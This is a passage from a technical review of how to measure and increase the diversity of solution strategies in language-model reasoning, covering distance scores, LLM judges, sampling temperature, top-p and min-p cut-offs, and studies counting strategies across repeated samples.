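Lee and colleagues traced the errors of bigram and embedding distance to two causes. One is scaffolding, meaning the restated conditions, common set-up steps and answer formatting that most solutions to a problem share whatever their strategy. To measure it, they calculated the share of correct solutions to the same problem that contain each word in a solution, then averaged over all words and solutions. The median across problems was 61.2%, though some of this overlap comes from ordinary words and symbols such as "the" and "=". Both scores were much worse at separating strategies on problems with above-median overlap.

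The other cause is paraphrase. The researchers rewrote solutions in two ways without changing the strategy. A light rewrite made only small local changes, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, and a heavier one also changed the presentation, for example from compact to wordy. The small changes alone pushed pairs with the same strategy farther apart than pairs with different strategies, and the heavier rewrite added little.

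Both causes affect the distances in the sum-and-product table. Deleting the scaffolding sentence that A and B share raises the distance between them from 0.33 to 0.62, while the distance between A and reworded A falls from 0.88 to 0.83. The gap narrows, but the order is still wrong because of the paraphrase.

*PLDiv* (2026) found similar weaknesses when it tested scores on sets of solutions that became steadily more alike. Paraphrasing distorted the word-based scores, and the distance-based ones mainly measured how widely the solutions were spread. The paper proposes a score based on loops in the data, on the reasoning that different solutions start from the same problem, separate, and meet again at the same answer. This score tracked the loss of variety better than the older ones.

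### Telling two strategies from three

A score could be wrong about many pairs and still rank whole sets correctly, because errors partly cancel in an average. Lee and colleagues checked this with a concordance test. They sampled 32 solutions per problem from each of three base models, kept the correct ones, and had the judge group them by strategy. For each problem, they then made 500 comparisons between two sets of four solutions, one with exactly one more strategy than the other. Concordance is the share of comparisons in which the set with more strategies gets the higher score, and guessing would give 50%.

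The scores did well when one set had a single strategy and the other had two. They did much worse on two strategies against three, and on three against four. The pattern held for sets of six, for four other embedding models, and for harder problems from OlympiadBench.

Simple counting accounts for part of the drop. Four solutions form six pairs, and most of the scores average a distance over those pairs. The researchers spread the solutions as evenly as possible over the strategies, which gives these numbers:

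| Comparison | Pairs with different strategies, smaller set | Pairs with different strategies, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| One strategy against two | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Two against three | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Three against four | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Going from one strategy to two changes four pairs, but each further strategy changes only one. A perfect distance measure would still rank every comparison correctly, while for a noisy one, the signal from each further strategy is only a quarter as large. Errors by the judge, whose labels define the right answer, also matter more when the real difference is small.

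Lee and colleagues then removed the averaging and measured how often a pair with different strategies scored higher than a pair with the same one. The scores did about as well as they had at telling one strategy from two, with large variation between problems. They conclude that the problem lies in the distances themselves. By the counting argument, averaging seems to make the problem worse, but either way these scores can't be used to count strategies.

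### Two verdicts on RPD

In the same pairwise test, embedding distance was the weakest score for all three models. Bigram distance was the strongest for two of them, and RPD did not surpass it, despite using a language model to summarize every solution. This seems to conflict with the test Ju and colleagues ran when they introduced RPD. For each of 100 problems with at least ten solutions, they used each method to select the two solutions it rated most different. An LLM judge then decided whether the two used different strategies.

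| Method of picking the pair | Judged different |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 27% |
| Embedding distance between full solutions | 40% |
| A language model's choice | 44% |
| Embedding distance between summaries | 48% |
| RPD | 53% |

The two results are compatible. RPD beat embedding distance in both tests, and Ju and colleagues did not try bigram distance. Their test also judges a method only by its top choice among the 45 pairs that ten solutions form, while Lee and colleagues' test covers ordinary pairs as well as extreme ones. In addition, Ju and colleagues used long chains of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens of trial and checking, and a summary probably helps more with those than with the base models' solutions.

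The 53% also depends on an imperfect judge. On 100 pairs with human labels, Ju and colleagues' judge was right 78% of the time, and it labeled 13 of the 50 same-strategy pairs as different. A method that never found two strategies would therefore score about 26%, nearly the same as random choice. If the judge's error rates were the same in the main test, the true success rate would be about 48% for RPD and 25% for full-text embeddings, which would widen RPD's lead. But the judge used the same step summaries as RPD, so a misleading summary could cause errors in both. RPD's five-point lead over summary embeddings is a difference of five problems.

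### Looking inside the model at the answer

Another remedy is to keep the distance and change what it compares. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, using the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. They sampled 512 responses from Qwen3-8B to each of 204 problems with at least four kinds of solution. Standard rules for the game count equivalent expressions, such as 7 × 5 − 10 − 1 and 7 × 5 − (10 + 1), as one solution.

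The researchers compared embeddings with hidden states, the vectors the model itself computes at each token as it writes. They took each from the full response and from the final answer alone. The figures below are the probability that two responses with the same kind of solution score as more similar than two with different kinds, so 0.5 is chance.

| | Full response | Final answer only |
|---|---|---|
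| Embedding | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Average hidden state | 0.58 | 0.92 |

Full responses separated the solutions barely better than chance, whereas hidden states at the answer and plain embeddings of the answer both separated them well. This is probably because the answer in the Game of 24 is the expression itself, which shows the whole solution. In the sum-and-product problem, every correct answer is "58", so its embedding is the same whichever strategy produced it. The hidden states at "58" could still carry traces of the preceding steps, but this experiment doesn't test that. Using hidden states also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

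### Scores outside mathematics

Embedding scores do better when the content of the text is what should vary. For *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), five experts compared sets of proposals from an idea-generation task. The Vendi score, which converts embedding similarities into an effective number of distinct items, matched their judgments in 87% of cases, and two other embedding scores did so in over 80%. Embeddings capture subject, which differs between two research proposals but not between two solutions to the same equation.

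Word-overlap scores are also less reliable on low-quality text. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), the accuracy of scores based on word sequences fell below 40% for low-quality sentences, while scores based on content stayed accurate. The test used single sentences rather than reasoning, but rejected responses are often low-quality, which suggests that comparing chosen and rejected responses by wording alone may be unreliable.

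Structural diversity in code can be measured with little compute. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) describes a program that reduces each hardware design to its ordered control keywords, such as "if", "case" and "for". Diversity is the number of different keyword sequences divided by the number of responses. Renaming a variable doesn't change the sequence, but adding an unnecessary "if" does, and two designs with different logic can have the same sequence.

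### Which score to use

Bigram distance is the sensible first filter for short solutions. It takes almost no compute, and embedding distance and RPD, which both need extra models, did not beat it in Lee and colleagues' pairwise test. Developers should use it only to remove near-copies and to flag prompts whose samples are all similar. The cut-off has to be low, because a filter that removed everything within 0.4 of A would have removed strategy B. A few dozen judged pairs from the developer's own data are enough to set it roughly. For long chains of thought, RPD is a reasonable alternative, although neither study compared it with bigram distance on such texts.

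Developers need a judge to count strategies or to check whether the two responses in a pair use different ones. At Lee and colleagues' prices, grouping up to 64 solutions for each of 10,000 prompts would cost about $470, so a common approach is to filter first and judge what remains. When the response itself shows the reasoning path, as in the Game of 24 or Countdown, a program can group the responses exactly, without a score or a judge.

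## Setting the temperature: what it changes in a chain of reasoning

Raising the temperature makes every token more random. A few tokens decide a response's strategy, while many more carry it out and often have only one right value. A higher temperature therefore makes the model try rare strategies more often, but also makes it more likely to make errors in carrying out any strategy.

### One choice and fifty chances to slip

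Suppose that at temperature 1 a model starts its solution to the sum-and-product problem with strategy A 90% of the time and strategy B 10% of the time. Fifty later tokens, such as digits and signs, must be exactly right. At each one, the model has a 0.1% chance of writing one particular wrong token that ruins the answer.

Temperature raises both kinds of odds to the power $1/T$. The odds of B against A are 1 to 9 at temperature 1 and 1 to 3 at temperature 2, so B's probability grows from 10% to 25%. The odds of each slip grow from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 32. A slip can happen at fifty points, and the chance of avoiding one falls at each point, so these reductions multiply.

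| Temperature | Picks B | Avoids all 50 slips | Picks B and is correct | PCMD | distinct@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% | 9.5% | 0.18 | 1.55 |
| 1.5 | 18.8% | 61% | 11.4% | 0.30 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 25% | 21% | 5.3% | 0.38 | 1.10 |

PCMD keeps rising with temperature because it excludes wrong answers. But a developer who samples eight responses finds slightly more strategies at a temperature of 1.5 than at 1, and far fewer at 2.

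Raising the temperature harms longer solutions more. With 500 exact tokens instead of 50, the chance of an error-free solution is 61% at temperature 1 and 0.7% at temperature 1.5. Real models do better than this because they can correct their mistakes.

Even among correct responses, a higher temperature doesn't always favor the rarer strategy. If B needs 100 exact tokens and A needs 50, B's share of the correct responses is 9.6% at temperature 1, 12.3% at 1.5 and only 6.6% at 2. The model attempts B more often at temperature 2, but so few of those attempts succeed that B's share is smaller than at temperature 1. High-temperature sampling can therefore shift a set of correct responses towards the strategy that needs the fewest exact tokens.

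### Flattening tokens and flattening whole responses

One might still expect temperature to flatten the distribution over whole responses, so that at temperature 2 each response's probability becomes proportional to its square root. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this a common misconception and prove it wrong. Their proof compares the weight that each procedure gives to a possible next token $v$. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of a complete response $y$ at temperature 1, let the sums run over all responses that continue the text so far with $v$, and let $\alpha = 1/T$. Then

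$$w_{\text{temp}}(v) = \Big(\sum_{y} p(y)\Big)^{\alpha}, \qquad w_{\text{power}}(v) = \sum_{y} p(y)^{\alpha}.$$

Temperature sampling sums the probabilities of all the continuations and then raises the sum to a power. Raising the probabilities of whole responses to a power applies the power before summing, so the two results generally differ.

Karan and Du illustrate this with three possible texts of two tokens each, whose probabilities are in the ratio 40:25:25. The first text begins with token a, and the other two begin with token b. The table shows how often the first token is a. The top row is their calculation, and the bottom row applies the same formulas to a temperature above 1.

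| Temperature | Power α | With token-level temperature | With whole responses raised to α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 39% | 56% |
| 1 | 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 47% | 39% |

Flattening the distribution over whole responses and applying temperature token by token shift the first token's probabilities in opposite directions. If token a opens a strategy with one usual wording and token b opens a strategy with two, flattening whole responses favors b only because its strategy has more wordings. Token-level temperature avoids this effect at the first token because it depends only on each token's total probability.

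A similar effect occurs when several tokens can open the same strategy. In the sum-and-product example, one token led to B, and its probability rose from 10% to 25% at temperature 2. If five different tokens lead to B, each with probability 2%, B's share rises from 10% to 43% at the same temperature. The strategies and their starting shares are the same in both cases, so temperature's effect on strategies depends on how the model phrases them.

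Karan and Du use the power distribution to sharpen a model's output. Their sampler repeatedly picks a random position in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to how likely the two versions are. On MATH-500, this nearly matched the accuracy of a model trained with reinforcement learning. It solved more problems than that model when both had many attempts at each one, but Karan and Du did not count the strategies used.

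### Tokens that decide the route

If a few tokens decide the strategy, it would help to know which ones. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposed the forking tokens hypothesis that replacing one token with another likely one can greatly change the rest of a text. For example, a story that begins "Billy woke up in a hotel" continues differently if "spaceship" replaces "hotel". The paper predicted that most replacements would affect only surface features.

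Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, used entropy to look for such tokens in mathematical reasoning. If the possible next tokens have probabilities $p_j$, the entropy is $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$. It is 0 when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two are equally likely. The researchers collected more than a million tokens from Qwen3-8B's responses to AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, roughly the entropy of a 60/40 choice between two tokens.

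The tokens with the highest average entropy were words such as "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since". Those with the lowest were word endings and fragments of code or formulas. The team called the top 20% forking tokens, and then gave them one temperature and all other tokens another:

- Cooling the forking tokens lowered accuracy much more than cooling the others.
- Heating the forking tokens gave much better results than heating the others, which could turn the text into nonsense.

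This agrees with the worked example. A token with a 0.1% risk of a slip has an entropy of about 0.008, which puts it in the half of all tokens where the model is nearly certain. Raising the temperature on those tokens causes most of the damage. If only the first step ran at temperature 2, the model would pick B 25% of the time and still avoid all fifty slips 95% of the time.

Entropy is a rough guide to strategy, though. A 90/10 choice between A and B has an entropy of 0.33, so the 0.672 threshold would treat it as an ordinary token and keep its temperature low. Entropy may also be high because the model splits its probability between "since" and "because", which doesn't affect the solution. The experiment also measured accuracy, which can improve without any new strategy.

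Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, separated uncertainty about words from variety in planning. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that occurred in the most solutions, with phrases such as "let's try a different approach". They measured how varied a model's planning was by the entropy of these phrases' frequencies. During reinforcement learning on Qwen models, this measure rose while token entropy fell, because most tokens belong to routine calculation steps and the model grew surer of them. Average token entropy can therefore understate or overstate how varied the planning is. However, the phrases don't identify specific strategies, since "let's try a different approach" can introduce any strategy or none.

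### What top-p removes

Top-p sampling with a cut-off of 0.95 prevents every fatal slip in the worked example, even at temperature 2. The right token at each of the fifty exact steps has a probability of 96.9%, so the cut-off keeps only that token. At the first step, A has a probability of only 75%, so the cut-off also keeps B, and the model would still pick B a quarter of the time.

That result assumes that each step has a single wrong token, but in a real vocabulary many tokens could be wrong. If ten of them share the 0.1% risk, their combined probability at temperature 2 rises to 9.1%, compared with 3.1% for one, because flattening the distribution raises the probability of each unlikely token separately. Without top-p, fewer than 1% of responses would avoid wrong tokens at every step. With top-p 0.95, five of the ten wrong tokens remain at each step, and about 9% of responses would avoid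 them throughout.

The same cut-off can exclude a strategy entirely, and a modest rise in temperature can restore it. At temperature 1 and top-p 0.95, the settings of the LLM-jp-4 recipe, an opening with a probability of 4% never appears if the only alternative has 96%, however many responses the developer draws. At temperature 1.5, its probability rises to 10.7%, and top-p keeps it.

A newer rule, min-p, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. If that fraction is 0.1 and the rule is applied after temperature, it would remove all ten wrong tokens at temperature 2 and keep strategy B.

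Neither rule can remove a wrong token that the model considers likely. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) found such tokens in arithmetic. They took 100 word problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved with greedy decoding and looked at the positions where the model's most likely next token was a whole number. At each one, they measured the sampling risk, which is the accuracy of continuing greedily minus the average accuracy when the model samples one token and then continues greedily. The risk was high at some positions, and these also tended to have high entropy.

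In one problem about the price of sports gear, the model had to give the cost of a pair of cleats. Its most likely token was "20", which led to the correct total of 115. If it wrote "30" instead, it then subtracted 20, priced the cleats at 10 and reached a total of 105. A cut-off based on probability can't distinguish this from a choice between two sound strategies, since the probability is split between tokens in both cases. The finding also complicates the idea of raising the temperature at all high-entropy tokens, because at some of them only one answer is right.

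Troshin and colleagues responded with selective sampling, which uses greedy decoding at risky positions and ordinary sampling elsewhere. They trained a small classifier on the model's hidden states to predict which positions are risky. The older methods, including top-p and min-p, all had much the same trade-off between accuracy and diversity. Selective sampling improved on that trade-off, mostly at temperatures above 0.5. They measured diversity as the share of distinct word sequences among correct answers, so the gain may come largely from rewording.

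### Heating current models

D'Aliberti and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol at five temperatures on 480 problems from ModeBench, whose mode counts don't depend on wording. They switched off the model's reasoning stage and sampled eight responses per problem at each temperature. The last column below is distinct@8 divided by pass@8, which is the average number of modes on problems the model solved at least once.

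| Temperature | Accuracy per response | pass@8 | distinct@8 | Modes per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.1% | 65.6% | 0.673 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 61.2% | 72.3% | 0.840 | 1.16 |
| 1.0 | 59.1% | 75.2% | 0.963 | 1.28 |
| 1.5 | 57.7% | 79.8% | 1.125 | 1.41 |
| 2.0 | 55.9% | 79.4% | 1.146 | 1.44 |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the number of distinct correct modes in eight draws (distinct@8) by 70% and lowered accuracy by about six points. Distinct@8 depends on both success and variety, so part of its increase comes from the rise in the share of solved problems, from 65.6% to 79.4%.

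The rest appears to be real variety. The average solved problem had 7.6 correct responses at temperature 0 and only 5.6 at temperature 2, yet those fewer responses contained more modes. Some of this increase is expected, because responses at temperature 0 are nearly identical. Between temperatures 1 and 2, modes per solved problem rose only from 1.28 to 1.44. In three of the five ModeBench tasks, a new mode is a new answer, not necessarily a new reasoning path.

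Turning on reasoning made a bigger difference than any temperature in the sweep. With medium reasoning, the same model solved 98.1% of the same problems and produced 1.62 modes in eight draws.

Other models reacted differently when d'Aliberti and colleagues raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 on 120 problems. Grok 4.3's distinct@8 rose from 1.608 to 1.658, but the confidence interval for the 0.050 change ran from −0.058 to 0.158, so it may not have changed at all. Its accuracy fell from 98.65% to 96.35%. Kimi K3's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 21.3%, and its distinct@8 fell by half. At 1.5, 696 of its 960 responses hit the length limit, compared with none at 1.0.

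Raising the temperature also adds little diversity when training has already narrowed a model's range of strategies. In a small Qwen model trained with RLVR and sampled without a top-p cut-off at six temperatures from 0.5 to 2, PCMD never exceeded 0.021 on any task with enough correct answers to measure it. A version of the model that rehearsed stored solutions during training reached 0.562 on graph coloring at temperature 1. The odds rule may explain the low scores. If training has cut strategy B to 0.01% of first steps, temperature 2 raises it only to 1%.

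Results from product design are similar. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) sorted 990 fitness-product ideas from GPT-4o by product features rather than wording. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories from 22 to 23 and distinct combinations from 89 to 97. The same number of ideas from people covered 28 categories and 209 combinations. At temperature 2, the model's text was often too garbled to sort.

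### Sampling at several temperatures

A developer can divide the samples among several temperatures instead of looking for a single best one. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested four Qwen3 models on five benchmarks in mathematics, programming and social reasoning. They drew 1,024 responses per problem at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one response at temperature 0. On average, the share of problems solved at least once was 7.3 percentage points higher across all the temperatures combined than at 0.6 alone.

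The combined set had about twelve times as many responses, so it would probably have solved more problems anyway. To check this, Wu and colleagues drew 13,312 responses per problem at a single temperature for one model on the 2025 AIME. The extra responses solved no further problems after GPT-5 screened out correct answers with invalid reasoning, whereas spreading samples over temperatures gained 6.67 points. This is good evidence that sampling at different temperatures can solve different problems, although the gain was only two of the competition's 30 problems.

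In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) typically drew 1,500 responses per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four models and three benchmarks. For nearly every problem, the success rate either rose to a single peak and then fell as the temperature increased, or was highest at temperature 0 and declined from there. The peaks lay at different temperatures for different problems, so the best possible mixture of temperatures beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of draws. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers chose a single temperature to suit the number of draws, $K$.

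The best temperature for four draws per problem may be wrong for a thousand, because temperature mainly affects problems that need about as many draws as the developer takes. A problem with a 1% success rate, for example, needs about 100 draws to reach a 63% chance of at least one success. With four draws it almost always stays unsolved, and with 10,000 it almost always gets solved, whatever the temperature.

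The second concerns the draws each problem loses when they are split between temperatures. Suppose two hard problems each have success rate $P_E$ at their own best temperature and almost zero at the other's. With an even split, only half of the $K$ draws help each problem, so its chance of remaining unsolved is about $e^{-P_E K/2}$. At a compromise temperature with success rate $P_C$ for both, that chance is about $e^{-P_C K}$. Splitting is better only if $P_C$ is less than half of $P_E$. With 100 draws, a best rate of 2% and a compromise rate of 1.5%, splitting solves each problem with probability 64%, and the compromise with probability 78%. Orly and colleagues found that problems of similar difficulty usually share a range of workable temperatures, so a good compromise tends to exist.

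### Why more solved problems need not mean more strategies

Changing the temperature can change which problems a model solves without leading it to new strategies. In one problem from Wu and colleagues, the task is to count how many times sin(7π sin(5x)) equals zero for x between 0 and 2π. By their account, the problem has essentially one correct reasoning path, which is to reduce the equation to sin(5x) = k/7 and then count the solutions for each whole number k from −7 to 7. Qwen3-4B solved it twice in 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9.

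Chance may explain even that difference. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a run of 1,024 attempts would still produce no successes about 14% of the time.

A model can also solve a previously unsolved problem by correctly carrying out a strategy it was already trying. In the sum-and-product problem, suppose greedy decoding always gives wrong A, which forgets the factor 2. A little randomness would sometimes restore the factor and produce strategy A. The problem would then count as solved and pass@k would rise, even though the model used no new strategy. Orly and colleagues describe a common group of easy problems consistent with this explanation, where greedy decoding fails but a temperature just above zero is enough to succeed.

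A developer choosing a temperature for preference data should record accuracy and PCMD separately, on the same prompts. A trial at two or three temperatures on a few dozen prompts would show whether a higher temperature produces new correct strategies or mainly more errors. The trial should use the same top-p as the full run, since the cut-off changes the effect of each temperature.

### Models without a temperature setting

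Developers can't choose the temperature for some of the strongest hosted models. Anthropic instructs developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k (a limit on the number of candidate tokens) when they call Claude Fable 5.2. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists 1.0 as the only permitted temperature and 0.99 as the minimum top-p if the developer sets it.

Whether OpenAI's models accept a temperature setting appears to depend on whether reasoning is on. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol exposes no temperature parameter, but d'Aliberti and colleagues varied it with reasoning off. A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, may explain the difference. It lists reasoning models as generally accepting no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 as accepting temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none". If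 the same holds for GPT-5.6 Sol, d'Aliberti and colleagues tested a mode that developers would rarely choose for hard problems.

There is little evidence on how temperature affects models while they reason. Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level problems at four temperatures from 0 to 1. Accuracy stayed between 54% and 56% with reasoning on. With reasoning off, it was between 8% and 9% at the three lower temperatures and 4% at temperature 1, a drop from seven correct answers to three. The study collected only one response per problem for each combination of prompt and setting, so it can't show whether the solutions became more varied.

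These restrictions matter less when developers sample from their own model, because they control every setting. When a hosted model supplies the responses, developers have to get more variety by changing the prompt or the reasoning setting, or by using more than one model.

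## How many strategies repeated sampling finds

In mathematics and code, small open models typically use two to four strategies per problem, even in 100 samples. The strongest hosted models solve far more problems but often repeat the same solution. But most of the evidence about these hosted models comes from counting different answers to puzzles rather than different reasoning paths.

### Counts in mathematics and code

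In *GuidedSampling*, Handa, Parmar and colleagues (2025) asked an unnamed model 1,000 times for the maximum of (x − y)/(x⁴ + y⁴ + 6) over all real numbers x and y. In 892 responses, the main idea was the AM–GM inequality, which states that the average of non-negative numbers is at least as large as their geometric mean.

These 892 responses show how strongly samples can concentrate on one theorem, but their errors came from how the model applied it. Handa and colleagues say the responses consistently reached a wrong answer because the model overused the theorem, yet the theorem does solve the problem. Applied to x⁴, 1, 1 and 1, it gives x⁴ + 3 ≥ 4|x|, and the same holds for y. Adding these gives x⁴ + y⁴ + 6 ≥ 4(x − y), so the fraction never exceeds 1/4, which it reaches at x = 1 and y = −1.

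For their broader counts, Handa and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, name the one concept that made each solution possible, then counted the different names among 100 responses to each problem. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 2.75 concepts per problem and used only one on more than a third of the problems. The table compares their results with those of Lee and colleagues, who counted strategies only among correct solutions to MATH problems that allow at least three strategies.

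| Study | Model | Problems | Samples | Temperature | Average count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, base | MATH, screened | 16 correct | 1.0 | 2.30 strategies |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, base | MATH, screened | 16 correct | 1.0 | 1.96 strategies |
| Handa and colleagues | Phi-4-mini | MATH | 100 | Not stated | 2.1 concepts |
| Handa and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | MATH | 100 | Not stated | 3.2 concepts |
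| Handa and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | HumanEval | 100 | Not stated | 2.75 concepts |
| Handa and colleagues | Average of several | OlympiadBench | 100 | Not stated | 3.25 concepts |
| Handa and colleagues | Average of several | GPQA-Diamond (science) | 100 | Not stated | 6.72 concepts |

The concept counts probably overstate the number of strategies. One HumanEval problem is to split a string into balanced groups of parentheses. The labels for its samples included "Stack" and "Parentheses Matching", which could describe the same program. The counts also include wrong solutions. For an olympiad problem about remainders, one label was Pick's theorem, which gives the area of a polygon drawn on a grid and is unlikely to have led to a correct solution.

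Ju and colleagues found even less variety in OpenThought3, a public dataset with 16 long solutions to each mathematics problem. They kept 1,600 problems with at least ten complete solutions and had Qwen3-14B compare summaries of the steps. For 58% of the problems, all the solutions followed essentially one strategy. This figure depends on one model's comparisons of the summaries. They also had no answer key, so some solutions may be wrong.

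### Why two strategies can be a good result

Many problems allow only a few strategies, so finding two may cover most of them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected human solutions to 80 American competition problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website where enthusiasts post their methods, and sorted them into 217 strategies, an average of 2.71 per problem. Although a whole community contributed these solutions, the average is only slightly above what Qwen2.5-3B covered in 16 correct samples. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different problems and grouping rules, but it shows that ten strategies would be an unreasonable target for most competition problems.

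Base models, which are trained only to predict text, also show more variety than models tuned with reinforcement learning. In Lee and colleagues' test, coverage fell after such tuning from 2.30 to 1.79 for the 3B model and from 1.96 to 1.76 for the 7B model. Developers who sample before this stage therefore have a more varied set of responses to use.

The variety in preference pairs depends on how evenly a model uses its strategies, so a model that finds fewer strategies can still produce more pairs that combine different ones. If three strategies have shares of 86%, 10% and 4% among correct solutions, sixteen correct samples contain 2.3 strategies on average, the same average as Qwen2.5-3B. However, two random samples use different strategies only 25% of the time. With two equally common strategies, sixteen samples contain 2.0 strategies on average, and half of all random pairs differ.

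### What larger budgets add

D'Aliberti and colleagues tested whether more samples would uncover solutions that a few samples miss, counting distinct answers rather than distinct reasoning paths. At the third difficulty level of ModeBench's graph-coloring task, they drew eight responses from GPT-5.6 Sol for each of 128 problems. All 1,024 responses were correct, but the eight responses to a problem contained only 1.16 distinct colorings on average, and 95.1% of pairs gave the same coloring.

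The researchers then drew 512 responses per problem from the same model, with medium reasoning, on 32 problems for each task and difficulty level. The number of distinct modes leveled off well below the number of known solutions. The gap was largest on the Python task, where the model found only one to four modes out of several hundred. In every task, including Countdown and MathIR, where modes are routes, doubling the number of draws added only a fraction of a mode while several remained unfound.

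A flat curve shows that the missing solutions are very rare, but the model may still be able to produce them. A mode with a 1% share has a 99.4% chance of appearing at least once in 512 draws, so a mode that never appeared almost certainly has a smaller share.

The more accurate models did not show more variety. On the first three difficulty levels, seven hosted models answered 99.1% of the questions correctly, with an average PCMD of 0.232, or about 1.3 effective modes. The most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.570, or about 2.3 effective modes. However, it answered only 27.3% of its questions correctly, so its PCMD covers a narrower selection of problems.

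Later runs also find fewer new strategies than earlier ones in competition mathematics. Yang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to solve each problem in several distinct ways within one response. They repeated this twice on 20 of the problems. Summed across the four models, the number of valid strategies rose from 144 after one run to 167 after two and 177 after three, or from 1.8 to 2.2 per model and problem. Gemini did best, but after three runs it had found only 39 of the 55 human strategies for these problems. Plain resampling would probably find fewer, because it doesn't ask for alternatives. Three runs are too few to show where the total would level off.

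People's answers to puzzles vary more than models' answers. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave people recruited online 100 puzzles with three to eight solutions each, and gave every puzzle to each of three models 100 times. They measured normalized entropy, which is 0 if every response gives the same solution and 1 if all solutions are equally common. People averaged 0.82, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.48, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.45 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.29. The models ran with default decoding and low reasoning effort, and more effort didn't consistently make their answers more varied.

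This comparison favors people because it sets many people against one model sampled repeatedly. A single person who solved the same puzzle 100 times might also settle on a favorite. The average gap was smallest for puzzles like the Game of 24, where the answer shows the calculation. People scored 0.68 on these puzzles and Gemini scored 0.63. Counts of answers may therefore exaggerate how repetitive the models' reasoning is, although this evidence comes from only one type of puzzle.

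### Why samples repeat

Samples repeat because a model gives most of its probability to a few continuations, even when many others would be valid. For example, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report this example in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, a study of next-token probabilities in 14 models. They tested whether a token was valid by forcing the model to write it, letting the model finish the text greedily, and having an LLM judge grade the result.

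Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that a few valid tokens held most of the probability, while the other valid tokens ranked far lower, mixed with invalid ones. A strict cut-off therefore removes valid tokens, and a loose one admits invalid ones. They also proved that these losses multiply over a response. If a cut-off keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of ten choices, only about 11% of the valid responses remain possible. Their tests mostly used open-ended prompts such as story writing, where almost any sentence can continue in many ways. The losses may be smaller for mathematics solutions, which involve fewer real choices.

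This explains why a model repeats itself, but not which solution it repeats. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, studied which solutions models repeat, using puzzles whose complete solution sets they knew. In their main task, a model assigns five entities to five values under a list of exclusions that leaves two, four or six valid assignments. They sampled six open-weight models 32 times per problem and called the most frequent valid solution the default. With six valid solutions, the default made up roughly 54% to 73% of a model's valid responses. If all six were equally likely, the most frequent would make up about 26%. Two models had the same default on 63% to 91% of the problems, depending on the pair, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

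The default was often the first solution a simple search would find. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each take one of three rooms, and Cara can't have room 3. Four assignments are valid. A search that assigns people in name order and tries the lowest room first puts Ann in room 1 and Ben in room 2, which leaves only room 3 for Cara. It then moves Ben to room 3 and gives Cara room 2. A search that starts with the person who has the fewest options gives Cara room 1, Ann room 2 and Ben room 3.

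Hou and Tang found that the models' answers matched the fewest-options search more often than the name-order search. They recorded the fewest-options search's predictions for new problems before generating any answers. The predicted solution was the most frequent valid answer in 63% to 69% of the test cases, compared with about 21% for a random guess. When they reversed the order in which the prompt listed the values, the answers shifted towards the solution that this search would then reach first.

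The rule predicts the models' answers, but Hou and Tang don't claim that the models carry out this search. The rule also depends on the task. When scheduling meetings, five of the six models favored the earliest possible time, and no proposed rule predicted the default for trip planning. The results may still apply to strategies, since a model could start with the same familiar technique each time and stop at the first answer it finds, but Hou and Tang counted only final assignments.

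### Training on one solution per problem

Ju and colleagues attribute part of the repetition to training data. They argue that reasoning datasets teach a model to settle on one path because they usually pair each problem with a single solution. To test whether training on several solutions per problem reduces the repetition, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base separately on two datasets of 300 examples. One had a single solution to each of 300 problems, and the other had three solutions, chosen for high RPD, to each of 100 problems.

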